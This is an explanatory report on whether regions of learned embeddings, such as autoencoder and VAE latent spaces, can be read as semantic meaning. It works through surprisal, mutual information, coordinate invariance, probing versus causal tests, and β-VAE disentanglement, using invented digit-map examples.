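# Can positions in learned low-dimensional embeddings be interpreted as semantic meaning?

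## What an embedding is and what it would take to read a position as a meaning

An embedding is a learned map from inputs, such as photographs or words, to points in a space of fixed dimension. The point for a single input is also called an embedding. Nobody decides in advance where pictures of cats should go, but after training they often lie near one another. People tend to give regions of the space names such as "cat" or "cheerful", based on the inputs they find there. Such a name may only be a convenient label, or it may describe something the network does.

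### From an input to a list of numbers

A computer stores a picture as numbers. A 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit, for example, is a list of 784 brightness values. An encoder is a function, now almost always a neural network, that turns such a list into a much shorter one. The network is a chain of simple steps, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed curve. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does its task. The short list is the input's latent code. If it has two entries, we can plot it as a point.

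Words don't come with numerical values as pixels do, so a language model (a network that predicts missing or upcoming words) starts from a table with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment. These numbers are random at first, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Each row has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in the older GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. Later steps in the network change a word's numbers based on the surrounding text, so "bank" can have different numbers beside a river than beside a loan.

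An autoencoder learns its codes without labels. It joins an encoder g, which maps an input x of d numbers to a code of k numbers, to a decoder h, which maps the code back to d numbers. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between h(g(x)) and x, summed over all the examples. If k equaled d, the two networks could simply copy the input, but a bottleneck, with k much smaller than d, forces them to find a shorter description. A short description can be enough because real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. Fleuret, in *Deep Autoencoders*, suggests that about a hundred numbers, such as the shape of the skull, the length of the nose and the lighting, might be enough to generate a million-pixel picture of a face.

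MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter from an introductory course, shows images of handwritten digits compressed to two numbers each. Images of the same digit landed close together, although the autoencoder was trained without digit labels. This is probably because the decoder is a fairly smooth function, so a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. If the codes for a 3 and a 7 were right next to each other, the decoder would have trouble reconstructing both accurately. In a language model, the similarity comes from context. "Dog" and "cat" both fit the end of "I hired a pet sitter to feed my", and "chair" does not, so training pushes the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" in similar directions.

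This is only a tendency, because the reconstruction error has no term that rewards placing similar images close together, and a flexible decoder can draw similar images from distant codes. The axes also don't have to match the factors a person would choose. Someone might describe a digit by its label, tilt and stroke thickness, but as the MIT chapter notes, nothing guarantees that training finds that description.

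### Measures of information

Surprisal is the simplest of the usual measures of information, which come from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so drawing a heart from a shuffled pack (p = 1/4) has 2 bits and drawing the ace of spades (p = 1/52) has 5.7. Calculating a surprisal for a region of an embedding requires a reference distribution, which gives the probability that a point lands in each part of the space. A small region may be improbable under that distribution, and some people take its improbability as a sign of high information and hence of meaning.

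Entropy is average surprisal, −Σ p log₂ p over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its usual outcome is unsurprising.

Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. The suit of a randomly drawn card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning that the card is red leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit, so colour and suit share 1 bit. Rank and suit share 0 bits because knowing a card's rank doesn't narrow down its suit.

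KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average extra information that one distribution P carries relative to another, Q. The formula is Σ P log₂(P/Q). If P describes the coin that lands heads nine times in ten and Q describes a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss, or 0.37 nats with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

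None of these formulas accounts for what an outcome means. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) says that messages often refer to things, but that this is irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, adds that a nonsensical message and a meaningful one can carry the same amount of information. For example, drawing the ace of spades has the same surprisal as drawing the four of clubs, regardless of what each card is worth in the game. However, Weaver allows that the engineering problem may still be relevant to the semantic one.

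### Three things "semantic" can mean

The weakest claim is that a human label fits the region. For example, a person looks at the inputs that map there, sees that nearly all of them are cats, and labels the region "cat". This claim is about the inputs and the person's vocabulary, so it can be true even if the rest of the network doesn't use that part of the embedding. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) calls a property observer-relative if it holds only under an outside interpreter's labelling.

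A stronger claim is that the model itself treats the inputs alike, so that it goes on to do the same thing with every code in the region. The two claims can pick out different regions. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) distinguish regions based on the true classes of the data from regions based on the model's own predictions. A fox that the model classifies as a cat lies inside the model's cat region but outside the human one. They build on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural human concepts are convex regions of a mental space, meaning that everything on a straight line between two members is also a member. They found approximately convex regions in models of images, text, audio and movement. This gives some independent support for looking for a concept in a region rather than at a single point,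 though in a classifier's last layer the convexity of the model's own classes is mathematically guaranteed.

The strongest claim is that the code refers to something in the world and can therefore be wrong. Correlation alone cannot establish this. Suppose a region is active for cats and occasionally for foxes. The mutual information between code and animal reflects both associations, but it doesn't make the response to foxes a mistake. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this problem for accounts of representation based on mutual information alone. The same worry applies to word embeddings. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, observe that word vectors are meaningful only relative to each other, and Quanta Magazine compares them to coordinates in interstellar space.

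Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it bears information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the third condition into an experiment. The experimenter copies the pattern produced by an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, then checks whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one that has the property. Philosophers still disagree about what determines what a pattern represents, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the misrepresentation condition.

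### Four tests

Harding's requirements of information and use apply directly to positions in an embedding. Geometry adds further difficulties, because a person chooses where to draw a region and training determines the coordinates. Four tests cover both Harding's requirements and these difficulties. In this report, a class's occupied region is the part of the space where nearly all inputs of that class land.

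- Separation: the class lands in the region and other inputs stay out.
- Prediction: the position of an input tells you properties that nobody used to draw the region.
- Stability: the reading survives retraining and a change of coordinates.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on the position.

A human label can fit a group of inputs if the embedding separates them from other inputs, but unless the label also predicts where new inputs will fall, it adds little to the list of inputs it came from. Claiming that the model treats those inputs alike requires evidence that the model uses their positions. Claiming that a position refers to something also requires an account of what would make it wrong, which none of the tests listed here provides.

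Measuring how well a region separates cats from everything else takes two rates, the share of cats that fall inside the region and the share of the region's points that are cats. The first rate is not enough alone, because a region covering the whole space would contain every cat. In spaces too large to plot, researchers usually rely on a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off latent codes. A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used the codes of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to predict whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was right 85% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time.

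A probe can succeed even if the class doesn't occupy a compact region. For example, if a property slightly shifts the first number in a hundred-number code, and the other ninety-nine vary widely for unrelated reasons, a probe can read the first number and classify every input correctly, while an input's nearest neighbours share the property hardly more often than chance. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, encountered this gap when comparing saved stages of small networks in training. Fifteen measurements of each stage helped predict how it would respond to a disturbance, relative to other stages of the same training run. When Truong used them to match stages across separate runs, they seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of runs with a scrambled placebo did as well or better.

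Prediction guards against circular reasoning, such as drawing a line around the cats and then reporting that the line contains cats. For the digit map, one might use the labels to draw the region of the 1s, then test whether position inside it also predicts the tilt of the stroke, which nobody labelled. In a more ambitious example, Tětková and colleagues found that the classes with more convex regions before models were trained on those classes tended to be the ones the models recognized better afterward.

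Embeddings are unstable more often than the pictures suggest. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly on measurements of gene activity in cells. The clusters came out much the same each time, but the distances between them changed considerably, enough to alter which clusters were closer to each other.

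Let f be the decoder and A any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. If we replace every code z by A(z), and the decoder by one that first undoes A and then applies f, the outputs are identical, since f(A⁻¹(A(z))) = f(z). The data therefore give no reason to prefer either version. The change loses no information, but it can expand one region and shrink the one next to it, so any interpretation based on size or distance must justify its choice of coordinates. Convex regions stay convex under stretching, rotation and shear, but not under arbitrary bending. Syrota and colleagues avoid the problem by decoding a path between two codes and measuring its length in the output space. They prove that the shortest such length is the same in all equivalent versions of a model, provided, among other things, that no two codes decode to the same output.

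To test whether a model uses the information in a latent code, one changes the code while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one part of the network holds the sum of the first two. To test it, one runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces that part's value with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

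They also build a network in which a region passes the separation test but fails the use test. One unit equals 9 when, and only when, the first two numbers of the input add up to 9, but the network multiplies that unit by zero before computing its answer.

Trained networks show something similar. When Elazar and colleagues removed every direction in BERT's final codes that a linear probe could use to detect the start of a phrase, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing the directions for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy to 62%, while removing equally many random directions cut it to 90%. But BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point. BERT may also use the boundaries at an earlier stage.

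More recent models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the codes of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of component features while the model was instructed to answer falsely. The features that a truth probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the Pythia language models through training. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest saved stage, but pushing the codes along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training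 stage.

Xun deliberately used the simplest push available, along one direction at one layer, so the models may still have used the property in some other form. A broader edit can fail because it affects too much. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could read spatial information in the image-understanding part of a model named BAGEL, but neither editing one direction nor removing sixteen had a spatially selective effect. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity. If so, an edit large enough to remove the information would also damage other abilities.

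## A two-dimensional map of handwritten digits: does a small region carry more information?

On a two-dimensional map of handwritten digits, like the one in the MIT chapter, some digits can take up more room than others. The 8s might fill a larger area than the 1s, because people draw the two loops of an 8 in many ways, whereas a 1 is often a single stroke.

It is tempting to think that a position in the small patch means more. The argument goes as follows:

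1. The images of one digit fill a small part of the space.
2. A random point would rarely fall there.
3. So it is surprising when an image lands there.
4. So the image's position carries a lot of information.
5. So the position means something.

An invented map can illustrate these steps with numbers. The ten digits are equally frequent, and all the codes lie in a square with side length 1. The 1s fill an area of 0.02, the 8s fill 0.15, and each of the other eight digits fills 0.08. The regions don't overlap, and each digit's codes are spread evenly over its region. The remaining 0.19 of the square is empty.

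### Surprising compared with what?

If a random point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, the probability that it falls in a region equals the region's area. Against this uniform reference distribution, the region of the 1s has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.02 = 5.64 bits, and the region of the 8s has −log₂ 0.15 = 2.74 bits. The argument works so far, because the smaller region has the higher surprisal.

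But the codes come from images, and they aren't spread uniformly over the map. One image in ten is a 1 and one in ten is an 8. If we take the codes themselves as the reference distribution, landing in either region has a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.32 bits, even though the regions differ in area.

Both calculations are correct. Learning that a code lies among the 1s gives 5.64 bits to someone who thought it was equally likely to be anywhere in the square, but only 3.32 bits to someone who already knew where images land and how often.

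The extra bits arise because the codes crowd some parts of the square and leave others empty. Averaged over the ten digits, the surprisal against the uniform reference is 3.75 bits. Of these, 3.32 bits concern which digit the image shows. The other 0.43 bits are the KL divergence of all the codes together from the uniform distribution, which we could estimate without any labels.

Surprisal can be high even when an image's position tells us nothing about which digit it shows. If training went badly and all ten digits landed mixed together in the same patch, with an area of 0.02, every image would still have 5.64 bits of surprisal against the uniform reference.

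Mutual information avoids this mistake because it measures how much learning the code reduces our uncertainty about the digit. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits. On the invented map, the code removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between digit and code is 3.32 bits. It would be the same whether the 1s filled an area of 0.1 or 0.0002. Overlap lowers it. If the 4s and 9s shared a single region and spread evenly over it, a code there would leave 1 bit of uncertainty. A fifth of all images would land there, so the mutual information would drop by 0.2 bits, to 3.12. Small regions may be less likely to overlap, but the code identifies the digit because the regions are separate.

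### A small region has less room inside it

An autoencoder has to redraw the particular 1 it received, with the right tilt and thickness, so positions within a region matter too. Suppose we divide the square into 100 by 100 cells, and the decoder can distinguish between cells but not between points in the same cell. Picking out one cell in the whole square takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits. The region of the 1s covers only 200 cells, so once we know the image is a 1, picking out its cell takes 7.64 bits. For an 8, whose region covers 1,500 cells, it takes 10.55 bits.

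The 13.29 bits for a 1 therefore consist of 5.64 bits for the region and 7.64 bits for the cell inside it, apart from rounding. If the region shrinks, its surprisal rises and the number of bits for the cell inside it falls by the same amount. In the extreme case, all the 1s land in a single cell. Their surprisal is then 13.29 bits, the most this grid allows, but the decoder draws the same 1 every time because slanted and upright 1s have the same code. If meaning includes distinctions of this kind, the smallest region has the least meaning.

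These numbers are upper limits, because the network might use the 1,500 cells of the 8s to record differences that nobody cares about. The numbers also depend on the grid. With 1,000 by 1,000 cells, picking out a cell takes 19.93 bits in the whole square and 14.29 among the 1s, though the difference is still 5.64. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't fix the size of a cell, while a variational autoencoder adds noise to its codes and has a KL term in its loss that penalizes precision.

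### The step from information to meaning

Suppose we accept the uniform reference and the 5.64 bits anyway. A square with sides of 0.141 across the border between the 3s and the 8s has an area of 0.02, so it has the same 5.64 bits as the region of the 1s. We can define a class as all the images that land in this square. That class fills the square by definition, so every step of the argument applies to it. If the argument were sound, any patch of this size would be as meaningful as the region of the 1s.

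We can also change the areas without changing the decoder's pictures, as long as the decoder undoes the change of coordinates. We can stretch the region of the 1s and shrink the region of the 8s until all ten digits fill equal areas. Every digit then has the same surprisal against a uniform reference, so the 1s no longer seem to carry more information, even though what the autoencoder can do hasn't changed.

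*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) works out how far such stretching can go. Anomaly detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data, often by estimating the probability density of the training data and picking out inputs where it is low. Density is probability per unit of area, or of volume in higher dimensions. On the invented map, the density is 0.1/0.02 = 5 among the 1s and 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 among the 8s.

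This method's failures had puzzled researchers. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, did not recognize pictures of house numbers as outliers. One explanation was that the models had estimated the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh show that the method can fail even if the estimate is perfect.

Their argument rests on the formula for a change of variables. Let f be an invertible function that moves each point x to f(x). The density at the new point is

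p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The quantity |det J(x)| is the factor by which f enlarges a tiny area around x. If f doubles the area, the same codes have twice as much room, so their density halves.

With the right f, we can make the density the same everywhere. In two dimensions, we replace a code's first coordinate with the share of all codes whose first coordinate is smaller. Then we replace its second coordinate in the same way, but compare it only with codes that have the same first coordinate. The codes now fill the unit square evenly. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the original density is above zero everywhere, so the invented map would need a few stray codes in its gaps and around its edges.

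In the new coordinates, a region's area equals the share of codes it holds. The region of the 1s therefore grows from 0.02 to about 0.1, and the region of the 8s shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.1. The uniform reference now gives 3.32 bits for every digit, which is what we got by counting images. An anomaly detector based on density can't distinguish unusual points from typical ones here, because every point has a density of 1.

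Equal areas are only one option. Le Lan and Dinh prove that we can choose almost any positive function s and find coordinates in which each point x has density s(x). Stretching one coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) is enough, because it divides the original density p(x) by that factor and leaves s(x). If we choose a density of 10 among the 8s and 0.5 among the 1s, the 8s now occupy the smaller region, with an area of about 0.01 compared with about 0.2 for the 1s.

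Requiring the codes to follow a particular overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian (the bell curve), doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while keeping the overall distribution the same. It first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates a small disc so that the two points trade places, and finally undoes the first change. Having axes that already carry a meaning doesn't help either. For example, we could record the tilt of a stroke as an angle or as a slope, and evenly spread angles don't produce evenly spread slopes.

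A related puzzle, much older than neural networks, concerns a cube whose sides are between 0 and 1 centimetre long. If all lengths are equally likely, learning that the sides are shorter than half a centimetre gives 1 bit. If all volumes are equally likely, it gives 3 bits, because the cube's volume must then be less than an eighth of the maximum. Whether a distribution is uniform therefore depends on the quantity we choose to measure. We could keep the 5.64 bits for the 1s by stretching the reference distribution along with the map, but it would then no longer be uniform, and we would need a reason to prefer the coordinates in which it was uniform.

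A trained network's coordinates are not random. Stretching the map leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, but a network may find some versions of the map easier to learn than others, so the size of a region could reveal something about how the network learns. Training can also give size a role, as in box embeddings, where a larger box stands for a more general concept. Neither possibility follows from the surprisal argument, which uses only the area.

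### Which comparisons survive

The probability that an image lands in a region doesn't depend on the coordinates. However we stretch the map, a tenth of the images are still 1s. But these probabilities do depend on how we divide the images into classes, as Le Lan and Dinh note about probabilities in general. If half of all 7s have a crossbar and we count those as an eleventh class, the entropy of the labels rises from 3.32 to 3.42 bits.

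The ratio of two densities also stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. Within the region of the 1s, the density of the codes for 1s alone is 1/0.02 = 50, and the density of all codes is 5. The ratio is 10 in any coordinates, and log₂ 10 is again 3.32 bits. For anomaly detection, Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising than density alone. To compute one, the user has to state a background distribution, which shows what the data are being compared with.

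Their example shows how much that comparison matters. They generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black and roughly one in a thousand white. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. But the black pixels covered a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white ones did, so black and white had the same density. Methods based on density would flag only a few dark grey pixels.

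A uniform reference can still be right if there is a reason to choose it. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that the density of ordinary data is the best score for detecting outliers if the outliers are uniformly distributed in the chosen space. The best score is the ratio of the outliers' density to that of ordinary data, so if the outliers' density is constant, only the ordinary density affects the ranking.

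They then estimated densities among the codes of ResNet-18, an image classifier, instead of among raw pixels. They used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, as the outliers. A random ordinary image scored higher than a random outlier about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 73% when they swapped the two datasets. Overall, the method was competitive with the leading alternatives.

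So density in a learned space can be useful, despite Le Lan and Dinh's result. But Järve and colleagues rely on an assumption about real outliers that may or may not hold. The digit map has no uniformly scattered codes for the 1s to stand out from. Crowded regions are also ordinary in anomaly detection, whereas in the surprisal argument, landing in one is remarkable.

Another way to justify an area is to measure it after decoding. The result that Syrota and colleagues prove for the lengths of shortest paths also holds for volumes. For a digit map, we would divide the region of the 1s into tiny pieces, decode them, and add up the areas of the decoded pieces in the space of images. Stretching the map would not change the total, because the decoder's rate of change would fall by just enough to compensate.

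Decoded area gives "small" a meaning that doesn't depend on the plot, but we have to choose a distance between images, usually the straight-line distance between their pixel values. A small decoded area would mean that the decoder produces a narrow range of 1s, but it wouldn't measure how well the map separates 1s from 7s.

### When a category earns its name

A better argument connects density with meaning. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks when a group of things is worth naming. "Thingspace" is an imaginary space with one dimension for each property a thing can have, so similar things are close together. Yudkowsky's example is "wiggin", an invented word for people with green eyes and black hair. The word is useful if green-eyed people are more likely than others to have black hair, or if people with both features share something else, such as a taste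 for ketchup. Otherwise, it is no better than saying "green-eyed and black-haired", and Yudkowsky calls it a lie, since naming a group implies that it is worth distinguishing.

The essay illustrates this with two abstract variables, Y with four values and Z with two. Suppose Y is hair colour and Z is eye colour in a group of 64 people, with Y2 being black hair and Z1 green eyes. Each cell in the table below shows how many people have that combination and, in brackets, how many would have it if eye colour and hair colour were independent.

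| | Y1 | Y2 (black hair) | Y3 | Y4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 (green eyes) | 12 (12) | 8 (6) | 1 (3) | 3 (3) | 24 |
| Z2 (other eyes) | 20 (20) | 8 (10) | 7 (5) | 5 (5) | 40 |
| Total | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Of the 64 people, three-eighths have green eyes and a quarter have black hair, so we would expect 6 to have both by chance, but 8 do. Learning that someone has black hair therefore raises the probability of green eyes from 37.5% to 50%. Learning that they have hair colour Y3 instead lowers it from 37.5% to 12.5%, while Y1 and Y4 leave it at 37.5%.

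The same excess allows a shorter description. In an efficient code, describing something takes about as many bits as its surprisal. "Green eyes" takes 1.42 bits and "black hair" takes 2, for a total of 3.42. But one person in eight is a wiggin, so a single word for the combination needs only 3 bits. If only 6 people had both features, that word would also take 3.42 bits.

Yudkowsky predicts that the mutual information in this table is above zero, but does not work it out. We can calculate it by multiplying each cell's share of the population by log₂ of the ratio of its actual number to its expected number, then adding the results. Only the Y2 and Y3 columns contribute, and they sum to 0.052 − 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.053 = 0.04 bits. Eye colour has an entropy of 0.95 bits, so hair colour removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about it, and "wiggin" would be a slightly useful word in this population.

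The most common combination is Z2 with Y1, which 20 people have. It doesn't warrant its own word, because we would expect exactly 20 by chance. Yudkowsky concludes that we should draw boundaries around "concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace". Going by the table, "unusually high" has to mean higher than the separate properties would lead us to expect, so being crowded isn't enough for a region to qualify.

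In the digit map, images of 1s tend to have no closed loops, little ink and a narrow outline. These properties occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, so "1" is a useful category regardless of how much area it fills. The patch across the border between the 3s and the 8s might be useful too. Images with nearby codes probably share some features, and a name for them could support a few predictions. We would have to check this on the images, as in the prediction test, because we can't infer it from the patch's area.

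### Does density need a distance?

Readers of the essay objected to the idea of density in thingspace. To say that a region is crowded, we need to know how far apart things are, and properties don't share a common scale. One commenter asked whether (2, 2, 2) or (4, 1, 1) is closer to (1, 1, 1). In a straight line, (2, 2, 2) is closer, at a distance of 1.73 rather than 3. If we can only move along one axis at a time, both distances are 3. The commenter suggested that this second measure might suit a list of unrelated properties, such as a thing's weight, energy use and number of copies of a gene.

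Yudkowsky replied that some ways of drawing boundaries don't need a distance. For those that do, the usual trick is to rescale the space so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, which Yudkowsky admits is ad hoc. Density requires a way to measure volume, and a distance is only one way to get it. But the objection remains, because Le Lan and Dinh's result shows that we can put the concentrations almost anywhere if we are free to choose how to measure volume.

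The forum post *semantic topological spaces* (2026) takes a similar view of the spaces inside neural networks, describing each layer as placing the same distribution of inputs in a new geometry. In pixel space, a slight change in lighting moves a picture of a cat a short distance, while shifting the picture sideways moves it much further. In the output of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, distance depends more on how confident the network is that it sees a cat. In the comments, the author calls the metric "a choice" and doubts that semantic distance has a universal one.

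Mutual information answers a large part of the objection. For the table of hair and eye colours, we needed only the probabilities of the combinations, not the distance between black hair and brown. The same holds for continuous quantities. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) shows that the mutual information between X and Y stays the same under continuous, invertible changes to either variable, whereas the entropy of X generally changes when X is transformed this way. *Beyond Normal* (2023) extends the result for mutual information to continuous maps that never send two points to the same place, including maps into a larger space. Rolling up the digit map like a carpet in three dimensions would therefore leave its codes exactly as informative about the digits.

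This holds for the true mutual information, but in practice we estimate it from a limited number of examples. Kraskov and colleagues' method estimates it from each point's nearest neighbours, which do depend on the coordinates. For one family of very skewed distributions, the method failed on the original numbers but worked very well on their logarithms.

We also have to decide which variables to compare. In thingspace, Yudkowsky compares one property with another, so we must know what the properties are. Two independent, normally distributed quantities with variances of 1 and 4 have zero mutual information. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new axis mixes the two quantities, and the mutual information between the new axes is 0.32 bits. The axes of an embedding are often mixtures of this kind. Comparing the whole code with something outside it, such as the digit or the tilt of the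 stroke, is therefore safer, because rotating the code doesn't change that mutual information.

Even then, mutual information doesn't determine where to draw a boundary. Knowing whether a code lies among the 1s gives 0.47 bits about the digit. Knowing whether it lies in a combined category of 1s and 8s gives 0.72 bits. The combined category scores higher because it divides the images more evenly, but hardly anyone would call "1 or 8" the more natural concept. To compare the two categories, we would have to look at what else they predict, such as the number of loops or the amount of ink.

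High mutual information also doesn't show that a class occupies a region. If we randomly shuffled the invented map's 10,000 cells, the 200 cells that held the 1s would be scattered across the square, and no clusters would be visible. The mutual information would still be 3.32 bits, because a list of where each cell went would let us identify every digit. It would also be 3.32 bits if the decoder ignored the codes and drew the same blurred digit every time, a failure that only the use test would reveal.

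## Variational autoencoders: codes whose precision is paid for in bits

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns how precise its codes should be during training. It adds random noise to every code, and its loss includes a penalty for keeping that noise small.

### A cloud for each input

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the model. Its encoder produces two numbers per axis, a mean μ and a width σ (a standard deviation). Together they describe a Gaussian cloud in the embedding space. One step of training then goes as follows:

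1. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a width for each axis.
2. The computer draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each axis and sets z = μ + σε, which is a random point from the cloud.
3. The decoder rebuilds the image from z.
4. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the KL divergence of the cloud from the prior. The prior is a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1 on every axis.
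5. Training adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

For one axis, the KL divergence in nats is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the total for an image is the sum over the axes. Four clouds show how the charge behaves.

| Mean | Width | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.89 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.16 |

A cloud with mean 0 and width 1 is identical to the prior, so its KL divergence from the prior is zero, and a sample from it gives the decoder no information about the image. Narrowing the cloud to a tenth of that width raises the divergence to 2.61 bits, and each further halving adds about 1 bit. The cloud with mean 2 is as wide as the prior but has a larger divergence than the narrow cloud, because it is centered away from the prior's mean. A cloud wider than the prior also has a divergence above zero. The divergence therefore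 only partly resembles surprisal, in which smaller regions carry more information, because it increases with any difference from the prior, not just smaller size.

### Information about an image, not about a class

The KL term applies to one input at a time. Suppose that on one axis, each image of a 1 has a cloud with standard deviation 0.2, and the means of these clouds follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 0.96. The KL term for this axis then averages 2.32 bits per image. Yet the 1s as a group have variance 0.96 + 0.04 = 1, exactly matching the prior. If the same is true of the other digits, the axis might record the slant of the stroke, but position on it alone can't help tell a 1 from an 8.

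The KL divergence from the prior can also be high when the code contains no information about the image. If the encoder gave every image the same cloud, with mean 2 and width 1, each cloud's divergence would be 2.89 bits, but the decoder couldn't distinguish the images. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, accordingly treat the average KL divergence as an upper limit on the information that the codes carry about the inputs. The average exceeds that information by the KL divergence of all the clouds together from the prior.

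Training tends to remove such waste, since moving the shared cloud to mean 0 would save 2.89 bits and lose no information. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, describe the usual result. Some axes have narrow clouds. The rest have a mean near 0 and a width near 1 for every input, and the decoder ignores them. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) therefore counts an axis as informative if its average KL divergence exceeds a threshold. This is a reasonable way to find the axes in use, but it doesn't identify what they are used for.

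### Why similar inputs become neighbours

In a VAE, the noise leads training to place similar images close together. Wide clouds take fewer bits, but they overlap, and a point in the overlap could have come from either of two images, so the decoder will sometimes draw the wrong one. Burgess and colleagues explain that this mistake adds less error if the two images look alike, so the loss is lowest when similar images are next to each other. "Similar" here means that the reconstruction error between them is small, and for pictures that error is usually computed from their pixels.

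The noise also trains the decoder on points other than the means. In *From Points to Spheres*, Shi (2025) trained a VAE on handwritten digits, froze the encoder and trained a new decoder using only the means. The encoder's distributions hadn't changed, but random points drawn from them no longer decoded to meaningful digits. Shifting a single coordinate by a fixed amount still produced smooth changes, and Shi leaves the reason open. The experiment suggests that a point between two codes may not decode to a sensible picture even if its neighbours do, because the result depends on what the decoder learned to do there.

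### β-VAE and moving along an axis

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which strengthens the penalty on information in the code. They hoped that each axis would then carry one factor of variation, such as the size or angle of an object. They reasoned that the prior treats the axes as independent, and many factors in the world are roughly independent too. For example, both small and big apples can be red or green. Researchers call a code disentangled if each of its numbers responds to one factor and hardly to the others.

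To see what an axis does, we encode an image, change one coordinate in steps from −3 to 3 while keeping the others fixed, and decode the result at each step. This range covers 99.7% of the prior. Higgins and colleagues did this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using β = 250. One axis turned the head, while others changed the expression or hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, where β = 1, the axis that turned the head also changed the person's expression, their gender and whether they wore glasses. On pictures of chairs, a β-VAE found axes for seat width and leg style without labels for either.

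Moving along an axis intervenes on the code, so it is a form of the use test. It shows that the decoder depends on the coordinate, but a person still has to name the change. Along one axis of the CelebA model, the pictures changed from an elderly man to a younger woman. We could call that axis age or gender, and the pictures give no reason to prefer either name.

Higgins and colleagues also proposed a score. They generated pairs of images that shared one factor, such as size, and differed randomly in everything else. They averaged the differences between the two codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from these averages. If size has its own axis, pairs that share size will differ unusually little on that axis. The score requires knowing the true factors, so it works best on images from a simulator.

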